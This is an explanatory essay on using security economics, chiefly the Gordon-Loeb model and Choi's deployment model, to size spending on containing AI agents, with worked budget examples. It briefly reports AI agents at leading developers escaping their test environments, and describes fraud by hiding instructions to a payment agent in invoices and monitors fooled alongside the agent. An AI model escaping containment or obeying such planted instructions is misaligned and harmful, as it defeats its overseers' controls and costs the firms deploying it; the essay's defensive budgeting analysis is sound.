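# Using security economics models to set spending on AI agent containment

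## What containing an AI agent costs and what it is meant to prevent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions, such as running code or moving money, with little human direction. When a customer wants a refund, a chatbot that drafts a reply leaves the decision to a person, while an agent with access to the payments system can send the refund itself. Containment means measures that limit what an agent can reach or do, or that stop it and limit the damage when it goes wrong.

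Companies that build or run AI agents must decide how much to spend on containing them. Security economics, the study of how much protection against attacks and failures is worth paying for, offers two main tools. Models of optimal investment, chiefly the one Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, calculate a budget from the size of a possible loss and how much spending reduces its probability. Loss-exposure methods such as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Both tools come from ordinary computer security, and agents may cause different kinds of losses, so this section describes what a company buys when it contains an agent and what it hopes to avoid.

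### The main measures

A company whose AI agent handles refunds can contain it in several ways. Isolation means running the agent in an environment separate from the company's other systems, so that its mistakes don't spread to them. Narrow permissions give it only the data and functions the task needs, so it can look up an order and refund it but cannot change a customer's bank details. Monitoring means that a person or another program watches what the agent does and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Human approval means that some actions wait until a person agrees to them. Shutdown stops the agent, and recovery repairs what it has done, for example by restoring data from a backup.

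*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) separates yearly security spending, on things like monitoring and incident response, from the architecture a company has inherited (its access controls, data separation and privilege boundaries). In Choi's model, the yearly spending lowers the probability of a breach, while the architecture determines how much damage a breach can do. The architecture also changes slowly, so a quick budget increase is unlikely to improve it much.

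Many companies seem to start with weak controls on their AI agents. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22 percent applied access-control frameworks consistently. Choi also cites an IBM finding that 97 percent of organizations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. Without the matching share among organizations that had no incident, that figure cannot show how much the controls would have helped.

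### Staff, computing power and lost usefulness

The visible costs of containment are people and tools. Engineers build the isolated environments, security staff answer the alarms, and outside testers look for gaps. For a developer of AI models, the salaries may be a smaller expense than the lost work on new models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during 2026 and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was already paying their salaries, but it also loses the work they would have done on new models.

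Monitoring also takes computing power, often because a second AI model has to read what the first one is doing. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it would not charge customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Because the percentage applies only to monitored work, a developer that used such a system on a quarter of its computing would raise its total compute bill by 5 percent.

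The overhead varies considerably between tasks, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report gives the system's target as an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which is quick for a human security team but slow for a program that can issue payments. Monitoring at that speed limits how long an agent misbehaves, but irreversible transfers need approval before they go out.

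Requiring approval can take a lot of staff time. If the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and a person spends two minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours a day, or four full-time employees, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. If only the largest 5 percent of refunds need approval, the work shrinks to 100 minutes. Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, since an agent that cannot open the customer database cannot answer questions that depend on it. Choi uses the term "security discount" for the gap between the amount of AI deployment that would maximize productivity and the smaller amount that makes financial sense once the firm counts security losses. A budget that lists only staff and software will miss this lost productivity.

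### Delay as spending

The cost of containment also includes delay. If the refund agent would save its owner $50,000 a month, holding back the launch for two months of testing costs the owner $100,000 in lost savings.

Developers face the same choice on a far larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay runs from November to January, and no incident prompted it, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy.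 Alignment work changes what a model tends to do, so only part of the delay is for containment.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing these steps as "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment."

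The cost of the six-week delay is harder to estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Existing models continue to sell during the delay, so Anthropic forgoes only the revenue that the next model would have added. At that rate, each 1 percent of extra revenue that arrives six weeks late comes to about $78 million. Customers who leave for a rival in the meantime would add to the cost. Amodei evidently has rivals in mind, since *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

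The true cost may have been lower. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, and shares don't usually rise on news of a large loss of profit. But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and the essay contained other news, so one morning's price is weak evidence. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay cost almost nothing, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone.

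The benefit of the six-week pause is also uncertain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research and development continue during the pause, so most of the lost time is recovered. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on better models. If the company did this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland writes, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The length of a wait is therefore a poor guide to how much time it gains. The estimate for the six-week pause also leaves out the value of better protection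 for the weights, which was one of the main reasons for waiting.

A developer can also trade computing power against delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. Moving computing from customers to safety reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities, while moving it from capability research delays everything that follows. In the model, the better source depends on how much customers stand to gain once the frontier work is finished. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the developer should take computing only from customers. In Gan's baseline, an early shift of computing from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a less pessimistic starting assumption. Gan chose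 the starting probabilities, so the results are better evidence about where to find the computing than about how dangerous AI is.

### The losses, and who bears them

A small loss might be the day that staff spend restoring a database an agent deleted. An agent might also pay the wrong account, expose customer records or take a service offline. Choi cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024, which falls in the middle of the range. Catastrophic losses are far larger and could put the company out of business or harm society more than the company could repay. In his essay, Amodei names cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over a model as risks of this kind.

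The company that deploys an agent and the developer of the underlying model are at different points on this range. A deployer decides what the agent can access in its own business, which is also where most of its plausible losses are: data, money and customers' claims against it. It usually cannot retrain the model or inspect how it works. A developer controls training, the test environments, the weights and the timing of release. Its losses can come from theft of the weights, misuse by customers and agents it is still testing, and a single flaw in its model may affect thousands of deployers at once. Developers also run their own agents internally, so one company can be in both positions. Even so, a developer can learn very little about what to spend from a budget that suits a retailer with a refund agent.

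In 2026 AI agents at leading developers left their test environments and reached outside companies, with no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). These incidents show that containment can fail at well-funded companies and give a first hint of how often, which a tally of past damage would miss. They show almost nothing about how large a loss could be. The incidents also had costs that a damage report leaves out. OpenAI cited one of them among its reasons for pausing part of its training for two weeks and expanding its monitoring, and insurers have begun to review their policies.

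### How companies set the budget now

A common way to set a security budget is to take a share of IT spending, usually the share that similar companies report. *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, a survey of the research behind such benchmarks, assesses the quality of that research and advises organizations on whether and how to use it. The method is weak for agents because the size of an IT budget is only loosely related to the damage an agent can do. Two retailers with the same IT budget would get the same security budget, even if one retailer's agent can only read order histories and the other's can send money.

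A company can instead start from compliance and buy what laws, contracts and auditors require. This sets a minimum, and it works tolerably well where the rules keep up with the technology. Amodei's proposed legislation would make several expenses that are now largely voluntary mandatory for developers, including risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

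The leading developers also use capability thresholds. A safety framework defines levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at each, so test results trigger the spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Alongside the new monitoring, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, Constantin reported. With a threshold, nobody has to put a dollar figure on the risk of a disaster. But a threshold only determines when stronger safeguards apply. Companies can't use it to judge whether the safeguards on either side of the line are worth their cost, or whether doubling them would be.

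Few of these costs are public in a usable form. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to report how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that the company's total bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Multiplying the two figures would not give the cost of containment, because research is only one part of that bill and safety work includes much besides containment. OpenAI's 20 percent is closer to a measure of containment but covers only monitoring.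 Neither company's percentage is a containment budget, because neither includes staff, lost usefulness or delay.

### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

Economists start from the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, summed over all possible losses. Suppose the company with the refund agent faces a 10 percent chance each year of a single $10 million loss if it spends nothing more on containment. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. Suppose also that spending $100,000 more would cut the expected loss to a half of that, $200,000 to a third, $300,000 to a quarter, and so on.

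| Yearly spending | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Saved by the last $100,000 | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | 3.3% | $333,000 | $167,000 | $533,000 |
| $300,000 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $83,000 | $550,000 |
| $400,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $600,000 |

The second $100,000 is worth spending because it reduces the expected loss by $167,000, but the third reduces it by only $83,000. If *x* is spending in units of $100,000, the expected loss is $1 million divided by (1 + *x*), and one more dollar reduces it by 10/(1 + *x*)² dollars. That saving falls to one dollar when (1 + *x*)² equals 10, so *x* is about 2.16 and the best budget is about $216,000. This is 22 percent of the $1 million expected loss with no spending. Under the assumptions of the Gordon-Loeb model,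 the best budget is at most about 37 percent of that loss.

Comparing total costs with total savings can easily lead a company to overspend. A budget of $400,000 lowers the expected loss by $800,000, twice what it costs, but the second $200,000 saves only $133,000. Under the rule, the company also accepts a remaining expected loss of about $316,000 a year, since reducing it further would cost more than it saves. The rule assumes that a company can add protection in small increments. This is roughly true of monitoring hours, but a new access-control architecture has to be adopted all at once, so the company then has to compare whole packages.

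The calculation treats the company as risk-neutral, meaning that only the expected value of outcomes matters, not how widely they vary. This is reasonable for frequent, moderate losses, which average out over the years and across the companies a shareholder owns. But the assumption matters a great deal for agents, because it ignores whether the company could survive a loss. A 0.1 percent chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss, $1 million, as a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million. If spending lowers the probability along the same curve, the best budget is also the same, $216,000, even though a company worth $50 million would survive the smaller loss and not the larger.

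## The Gordon-Loeb model of optimal security spending

The $216,000 budget for the refund agent rested on an invented curve, and another curve would have given a different answer. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (*ACM Transactions on Information and System Security*), solved the same problem for two families of curves and found that the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, call the model foundational, and Gordon and Loeb still recommend the 37 percent ceiling in 2026.

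### The quantities in the model

The model describes a company that decides once, for a single period, how much extra protection to buy for one asset. Gordon and Loeb had things like a customer list or an accounts ledger in mind. Here the asset is whatever an AI agent could damage, and the period is a year. Four quantities matter:

- λ (lambda) is the loss in dollars if a breach happens.
- *t* is the probability that a threat arises during the year.
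- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that a threat, once it arises, causes the loss if the company spends nothing more.
- *z* is the amount the company spends on extra security.

In the model the company cannot change λ or *t*, so Gordon and Loeb multiply them into one number, *L* = *t*λ. The expected loss without extra spending is then *vL*.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. A successful fraud would cost the company $20 million (λ). Each year there is a 50 percent chance that someone attempts one (*t* = 0.5), perhaps by hiding instructions to the agent in an invoice. With today's controls, an attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time (*v* = 0.4). *L* is therefore $10 million, the yearly chance of the loss is 20 percent, and the expected loss is $4 million a year.

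The breach probability function, *S*(*z*, *v*), gives the vulnerability that remains after the company has spent *z*. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

1. A system that nobody can breach stays that way whatever the company spends: *S*(*z*, 0) = 0.
2. Spending nothing changes nothing: *S*(0, *v*) = *v*.
3. Each extra dollar lowers the vulnerability, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money the company can bring the vulnerability as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

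The model depends most on the third assumption. It implies that even a very small amount of spending helps, which would be odd for a company starting from nothing. Gordon and Loeb therefore suppose that the company already has some security staff and tools and is deciding how much to add. They also assume that the curve is smooth. They concede that security purchases often come in lumps, but argue that a smooth curve is a reasonable first approximation because a company can usually spread the spending over small increments.

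Some containment measures limit the damage from a breach without reducing its probability. Narrow permissions, for example, may only lower the loss λ, which the model holds fixed. This hardly matters for a risk-neutral company, because a payment limit that halves the loss lowers the expected loss as much as a monitor that halves the probability of a breach.

### Solving for the best budget

Extra spending of *z* reduces the expected loss by (*v* − *S*)*L* and costs *z*. The company wants the difference between the two to be as large as possible, which happens where

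−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

The term ∂S/∂z is the slope of the curve, the change in vulnerability per extra dollar, and it is negative because spending reduces vulnerability. Its magnitude times *L* is the expected loss, in dollars, that one more dollar of spending removes. The equation therefore expresses the rule from the previous section, that the company should spend until the last dollar saves a dollar. Since returns always diminish, at most one budget satisfies it. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

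If the company with the payment agent faces the curve *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*), with *z* in millions of dollars, the first million halves the vulnerability. The expected loss is 4/(1 + *z*) million dollars, and one more dollar of spending reduces it by 4/(1 + *z*)² dollars. At the best budget, that reduction equals one dollar, so *z* = √4 − 1 = 1. The company therefore spends $1 million, and an expected loss of $2 million remains.

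| Extra spending | Remaining vulnerability | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Saved by the next dollar | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 20% | $4.00m | $4.00 | $4.00m |
| $0.5m | 26.7% | 13.3% | $2.67m | $1.78 | $3.17m |
| $1m | 20% | 10% | $2.00m | $1.00 | $3.00m |
| $2m | 13.3% | 6.7% | $1.33m | $0.44 | $3.33m |
| $3m | 10% | 5% | $1.00m | $0.25 | $4.00m |

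A company that spends $3 million is no better off, on average, than one that spends nothing. At the best budget, the company still has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $20 million. Many boards would balk at that risk, which is acceptable here because the model assumes the company is risk-neutral.

### Power curves and exponential curves

Gordon and Loeb solved the equation for two families of curves. Members of the power family have the form

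S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The payment agent's curve is the simplest member, with β equal to 1 and α equal to 1 per million dollars. The best budget for the whole family is

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

or zero if αβ*vL* is 1 or less. When β is 1 the budget grows roughly with the square root of the expected loss. If a successful fraud cost $80 million instead of $20 million, the expected loss would be four times as large, at $16 million, but the best budget would only triple, to $3 million.

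More productive spending doesn't always call for a larger budget. With β at 2, the payment agent's best budget is still exactly $1 million, but the remaining expected loss drops from $2 million to $1 million. With β at 3, the best budget falls to about $860,000 because the company can get the protection it wants for less money.

Members of the exponential family have the form

S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

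With α at 1 per million dollars, each million multiplies the remaining vulnerability by *v*. For the payment agent, the first million takes it from 40 percent to 16 percent and the second to 6.4 percent. The best budget is

z = ln(−αvL ln v)/(−α ln v)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It comes to about $1.42 million, or 35 percent of the expected loss, and leaves $1.09 million of expected loss. So two curves that start from the same vulnerability and satisfy the same three assumptions give budgets 42 percent apart.

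In the exponential family, spending also does little when the vulnerability is very high. If *v* is 0.95, a million dollars multiplies the vulnerability by 0.95, a reduction of only 5 percent. With *L* at $10 million, the best budget is zero when the vulnerability is above roughly 89 percent or below about 3 percent. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a company may do best to concentrate on assets of moderate vulnerability. Their example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting is a company's plan to sell a business unit, once the plan is almost public knowledge and too many people could leak it for monitoring to help.

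Applying this advice to AI agents would be risky. An agent with broad access and no controls has a vulnerability near 100 percent, yet cheap first steps, such as removing passwords it doesn't need, probably help a great deal. On the exponential curve, spending does not help at all when vulnerability is exactly 100 percent. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the exponential family in its basic form therefore cannot describe any real threat. On power curves, the budget never falls as vulnerability rises.

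Gordon and Loeb later worked through a whole company's budget with Lei Zhou, in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016). Their hypothetical manufacturer sorts its data into 20 groups by value and probability of a breach, then spends on each group in $1 million steps as long as each step reduces the expected loss by at least $1 million. They assume that spending reduces risk faster where vulnerability is higher. A group worth $100 million with a 20 percent chance of a breach gets $4 million. A group of the same value with an 80 percent chance gets only $3 million, although its expected loss is four times as large, because the first $3 million removes more than 98 percent of that loss. To set its budget, a company therefore needs to know both how large its expected loss is and how quickly spending reduces it, and the second is much harder to find out.

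All these solutions treat security as something the company uses up within the period. Krutilla and colleagues instead treat it as an asset that wears out gradually, which suits isolated environments and access controls better than monitoring hours. In their model, the last dollar spent on controls has to save only the return it could have earned elsewhere each year plus the share of the asset that wears out. If the payment company could earn 5 percent on its money and its controls lose a quarter of their value each year, the last dollar has to save 30 cents a year instead of a dollar. The company should build up about $2.65 million of controls, spend about $660,000 a year maintaining them, and accept a remaining expected loss of $1.1 million, a little over half of the base case. Using the one-period model for controls that last therefore leads to too little protection.

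### Where the 37 percent comes from

On the payment agent's curve, the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, which is lower than the 37 percent ceiling. For every power curve with β equal to 1, the best budget divided by the expected loss equals *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of the original vulnerability that remains at that budget. This product reaches its maximum of one quarter when *r* is one half, which happens only when α*vL* equals 4. The payment agent is at that point, with an expected loss of $4 million, a budget of $1 million and half the vulnerability remaining. If the expected loss were larger or smaller, the share would be lower, at about 19 percent for $16 million and about 21 percent for $2 million.

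The largest possible share rises with β. Gordon and Loeb show that it equals (β/(β + 1))^(β+1), which is 30 percent for β equal to 2 and 35 percent for β equal to 10. As β grows without limit, it approaches 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For exponential curves, the share is (ln *x*)/*x*, where *x* stands for −α*vL* ln *v*. Its maximum is also 1/*e*, reached when *x* equals *e*.

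The same limit held for two apparently unrelated families of curves, which suggested a general law. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every smooth curve that met their three assumptions. It doesn't, but *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) showed that it holds if the breach probability *S* never rises with spending and is log-convex, which means that the logarithm of *S* is a convex function of spending. Each further dollar then removes the same percentage of the remaining vulnerability as the dollar before it, or a smaller percentage.

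This condition is stricter than Gordon and Loeb's third assumption, which requires only that each dollar remove fewer percentage points than the last. The payment agent's curve meets the stricter condition because the first million removes half of the vulnerability, the second removes a third of what is left, and the third removes a quarter of what is left after that. An exponential curve only just meets it, since every million removes the same percentage of what is left.

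Lelarge's proof is short. Call the original expected loss *E* and the expected loss that remains at the best budget *R*. At that budget, one more dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is a proportion 1/*R* of what remains. Because the curve is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Going back from the best budget to zero spending, the expected loss must therefore grow by a factor of at least *e*^(*z*/*R*), so

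E ≥ R × e^(z/R)

Rearranging gives

z/E ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R)

The right-hand side has the form *y* × *e*^(−*y*), which has its maximum of 1/*e* at *y* = 1. A company therefore reaches the 1/*e* ceiling only if its spending equals the remaining expected loss and each dollar spent cut the loss remaining at that point by the same percentage.

Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, also proved the ceiling for log-convex curves. According to Krutilla and colleagues, Baryshnikov showed that log-convexity is necessary too. That cannot be true of every individual curve, since a slight kink far out on the payment agent's curve would stop it being log-convex without changing the best budget of 25 percent. Without log-convexity, a company has no general guarantee and has to work out the share for its own curve.

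### Curves that break the ceiling

Willemson had already settled the open question six years earlier. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers an asset that the company can secure completely for a price *b*. Up to that price the remaining vulnerability is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

and beyond it the vulnerability is zero. For *k* above 1, each dollar removes fewer percentage points than the last, as Gordon and Loeb require, but it removes a growing percentage of what is left, so the curve isn't log-convex. Gordon and Loeb also require that the vulnerability never quite reach zero. Willemson meets this demand by replacing the far end of the curve with a tail that only approaches zero. The replacement begins beyond the best budget, so it leaves the answer unchanged.

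The largest possible share on these curves is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k*−1), which approaches 50 percent as *k* falls toward 2. If complete security for the payment agent cost $4 million and *k* were just above 2, the best budget would be about $2 million, twice the base case.

As *k* falls further towards 1, the curve becomes almost a straight line to zero and the share approaches 100 percent. Willemson obtains this result by dropping the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous. Dropping it seems unnecessary, because the second derivative is discontinuous only at the price *b*, and the replacement tail removes that point too. So it seems the optimal budget can be nearly the whole expected loss even under the original assumptions. But spending that much brings little profit. With *k* at 1.01 and a price of $3.86 million for complete security, the payment company should spend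 $3.82 million, for an average gain of only about $140,000.

Kjell Hausken's curves depart further from the model, because on some of them the returns to spending first rise and then fall. One example, in the notation Willemson uses for it in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model*, is

S = v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)), with γ > 0 and φ > 0

When γ is small, the first dollars spent reduce the vulnerability very little. If γ is 0.01 and φ is 3 for the payment agent, spending the base case's $1 million lowers the vulnerability only from 40 to 34 percent. That lowers expected losses by about $640,000, so the company would do better to spend nothing. The best budget is $2.3 million, or 57 percent of the expected loss without any spending, and it brings the vulnerability below 4 percent.

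On such a curve, a small change in the estimated vulnerability can also cause a large change in the optimal budget. If the payment agent's vulnerability were 24 percent, the company should spend nothing more, but at 25 percent it should spend $2.1 million, or 84 percent of its expected loss. Nobody can estimate an AI agent's vulnerability to within one percentage point, so a company that suspects it faces this kind of curve needs to compare a few substantial packages instead of adjusting last year's figure.

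There is little evidence about which curve describes real security spending. Willemson discusses a study of Japanese companies in which Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura found that the exponential family fitted data on email viruses better than the power family did. They compared only those two families, and other curves could produce the same pattern, so Willemson calls the support "rather remote." Krutilla and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Scott Farrow and Jules Szanton conclude that the shape is an empirical question and that numerous plausible curves could put the best budget above 37 percent. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the rule does not always hold when Lelarge's assumptions fail. A company with an AI agent could learn something about its own curve by repeating the same attacks as it adds each control, though its testers will not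 think of every attack.

### Containment that works only when it is complete

Lelarge derives log-convexity from a model of security that also helps to show which kinds of containment fit that condition. A company can choose from many protections, each with its own price, and an attack must get past all those the company has bought. If the protections fail independently, the attack's chance of success is the product of their failure probabilities. A sensible company buys the most effective protection per dollar first, so each further dollar removes a smaller percentage of the remaining vulnerability. The model describes layers of defense quite well. For example, a fraudulent invoice that tricks the payment agent must also get past the monitor and then the person who approves large transfers.

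The layers have to be independent, though. If the monitor uses the same AI model as the agent, an invoice that deceives one may well deceive the other, and the second layer adds less protection than you would expect from its test results.

The 37 percent ceiling can be too low when the money goes toward closing off routes. Suppose the payment agent can send money through the company's payment system, through a browser logged in to the bank, or by running code on a server that stores the bank's access keys. An attacker who controls the agent needs only one of these routes. If closing each route costs $800,000, closing two costs $1.6 million and may leave the vulnerability close to 40 percent. Closing all three costs $2.4 million and might reduce the vulnerability to 4 percent, which would cut the expected loss from $4 million to $400,000. Closing all three is clearly worthwhile, even though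 it costs 60 percent of the original expected loss. A manager who applied the 37 percent ceiling could spend only $1.47 million, which would close one route and barely reduce the vulnerability.

Hausken (2014), in *Returns to information security investment*, models this kind of case with concave curves, where a company must spend a substantial amount before it deters most attackers. In the extreme case, the curve is a step, and the breach probability stays the same until spending reaches a certain level, then drops to zero. The company then compares the price of the complete measure with the expected loss it removes, rather than weighing each additional dollar, and buys all of it or none.

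Measures that cannot be bought in part cause a similar difficulty, even when they work as layers. Lelarge's derivation assumes that a company can buy a fraction of each protection and get a corresponding fraction of its effect on the logarithm of the breach probability. This is a fair approximation when each protection costs little relative to the whole budget, but it fails for an isolated environment that costs $3 million and does nothing until engineers finish it.

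Gordon and Loeb recognized part of this problem. Their ceiling assumes that new security has no fixed costs, and they note that a fixed cost would raise total spending as a share of the expected loss. If the payment company had to spend $500,000 on setup before any further spending could reduce its losses, its best total would be $1.5 million, or 37.5 percent of its expected loss, just above the ceiling. If setup cost more than $1 million, the company should buy nothing, because its spending and remaining losses together would exceed the $4 million it expects to lose without the investment.

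A weaker limit holds for all of these curves. Protection cannot save more than the whole expected loss, so a risk-neutral company should never spend more than that. For the payment agent, this limit is $4 million. To decide whether spending between the $1.47 million ceiling and this limit is justified, the company has to rely on what it knows about its own controls.

### The exclusion of catastrophic losses

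Gordon and Loeb also restrict the size of the loss, λ. They assume that it is below some very large number *M*, whose value they do not specify, and write that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other situations in which a loss could be catastrophic.

Gordon and Loeb explain in their fifth footnote that risk-neutrality becomes an unrealistic assumption once the loss reaches *M*, because decision makers would rather lose the expected value for certain than risk a catastrophic loss. In another footnote, they add that the best budget rises with the decision maker's aversion to risk. The model's budget is therefore likely to be too low for catastrophic losses, and 37 percent of the expected loss no longer works as a ceiling, even on a log-convex curve.

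The formula can be applied to such losses. If the payment agent could cause a loss of $2 billion, with the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss would be $400 million. The best budget would be √400 − 1, or $19 million, which is less than 5 percent of the expected loss. The remaining vulnerability would be 2 percent and the yearly chance of the loss 1 percent. A company worth $500 million would therefore be accepting a nearly 10 percent chance of ruin over a decade, because further protection would cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

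In September 2026 Gordon, Loeb and Zhou published *Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective*, which applies the model to attacks that use AI. (This is not the similarly titled survey of budget benchmarks.) They recommend that companies generally spend no more than 37 percent of the expected loss, according to their university's announcement, *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). In the announcement, Gordon says that AI has increased both the number and the size of cyberattacks. The model is static, but according to the paper, companies can keep updating their estimates of the attack probability, the potential loss and the effectiveness of their spending as conditions change.

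The announcement lists eight difficulties that companies face when they set a budget, one of which is that catastrophic losses are especially hard to quantify. The 2002 article also mentioned this estimation problem. The objection in the fifth footnote is separate and would remain even if the company knew the exact loss. The announcement doesn't include that objection. It does count harm to national security among the spillover costs that companies should consider, although the 2002 article had set national assets aside.

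The advice to keep updating makes the omission more serious. A company that gives its agent more authority each year will keep raising its estimate of λ and recalculating its budget with the same formula. At some point λ may pass *M*, and nothing in the calculation will show that it has.

The company could choose its own *M* in advance, such as the largest loss it could pay and stay in business. If the owner of the payment agent has $500 million in capital, a $20 million fraud is well below that limit and a $1 million budget is defensible. If it has $15 million, the fraud is above the limit.

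## Spending when deployment choices and attackers change the risk

The payment agent's $1 million budget assumed that a fraud would cost $20 million, that someone would attempt one in half of all years, and that one attempt would not make another more likely. None of these is fixed for an AI agent, because the company decides what the agent may do and how widely to use it, attackers respond to how well it is protected, and a trick that works once often works again.

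### Choosing deployment and defense together

In Choi's model, a company chooses both how widely to use AI, α, and how much to spend on defense, *d*. It takes as given the capability of the AI, θ, its own readiness to benefit from AI, μ, and the severity of a breach, λ. (In the Gordon-Loeb model λ was a loss in dollars. Here it is an index.) The company's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

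The first term is the value of using AI, and the second is the cost of reorganizing work around it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss from a breach. The probability of a breach is α/(α + *d*), which rises with deployment and falls with defense, and the damage from a breach is λαθ. If breaches were impossible, the company would choose α = θ + μ.

For any given deployment, one more unit of defense reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + *d*)². Setting this equal to one gives α + *d* = α√(λθ), so the best defense is

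d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

or zero if λθ is 1 or less. Up to this point the calculation is the Gordon-Loeb one, on the payment agent's curve with different units.

The difference is that the company can now change α as well. With the best defense in place, the breach probability is 1/√(λθ) and the remaining expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the cost of the defense gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1), and profit becomes

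π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

which is highest when

α* = θ + μ − 2√(λθ) + 1

With λ at 4 and μ at 5, the results are as follows.

| Capability θ | Deployment if breaches were impossible | Best deployment α* | Best defense d* | Breach probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 21 | 6 | 42 | 12.5% | 18 |

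When capability rises from 1 to 4, the company should cut deployment from 3 to 2 and double its defense from 3 to 6. The first unit of deployment becomes worth 3 more, but the security cost of each unit rises by 4, from 3 to 7. A company that upgraded and kept deployment at 3 would need 9 units of defense and would earn only 1.5.

Deployment starts to grow again once θ exceeds λ, but profit takes longer to recover. A company with a system of capability 1 should refuse every upgrade below capability 9. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap" and notes that competition might push companies to upgrade anyway.

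The result holds only if more capable agents get broader authority. Choi's general formula for the damage is λα*a*(θ), where *a* measures an agent's authority, meaning the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and the actions it may take. The table assumes that *a* equals θ. Choi presents this assumption as a description of companies whose controls lag behind their AI, and says that no existing dataset records how authority changes with capability.

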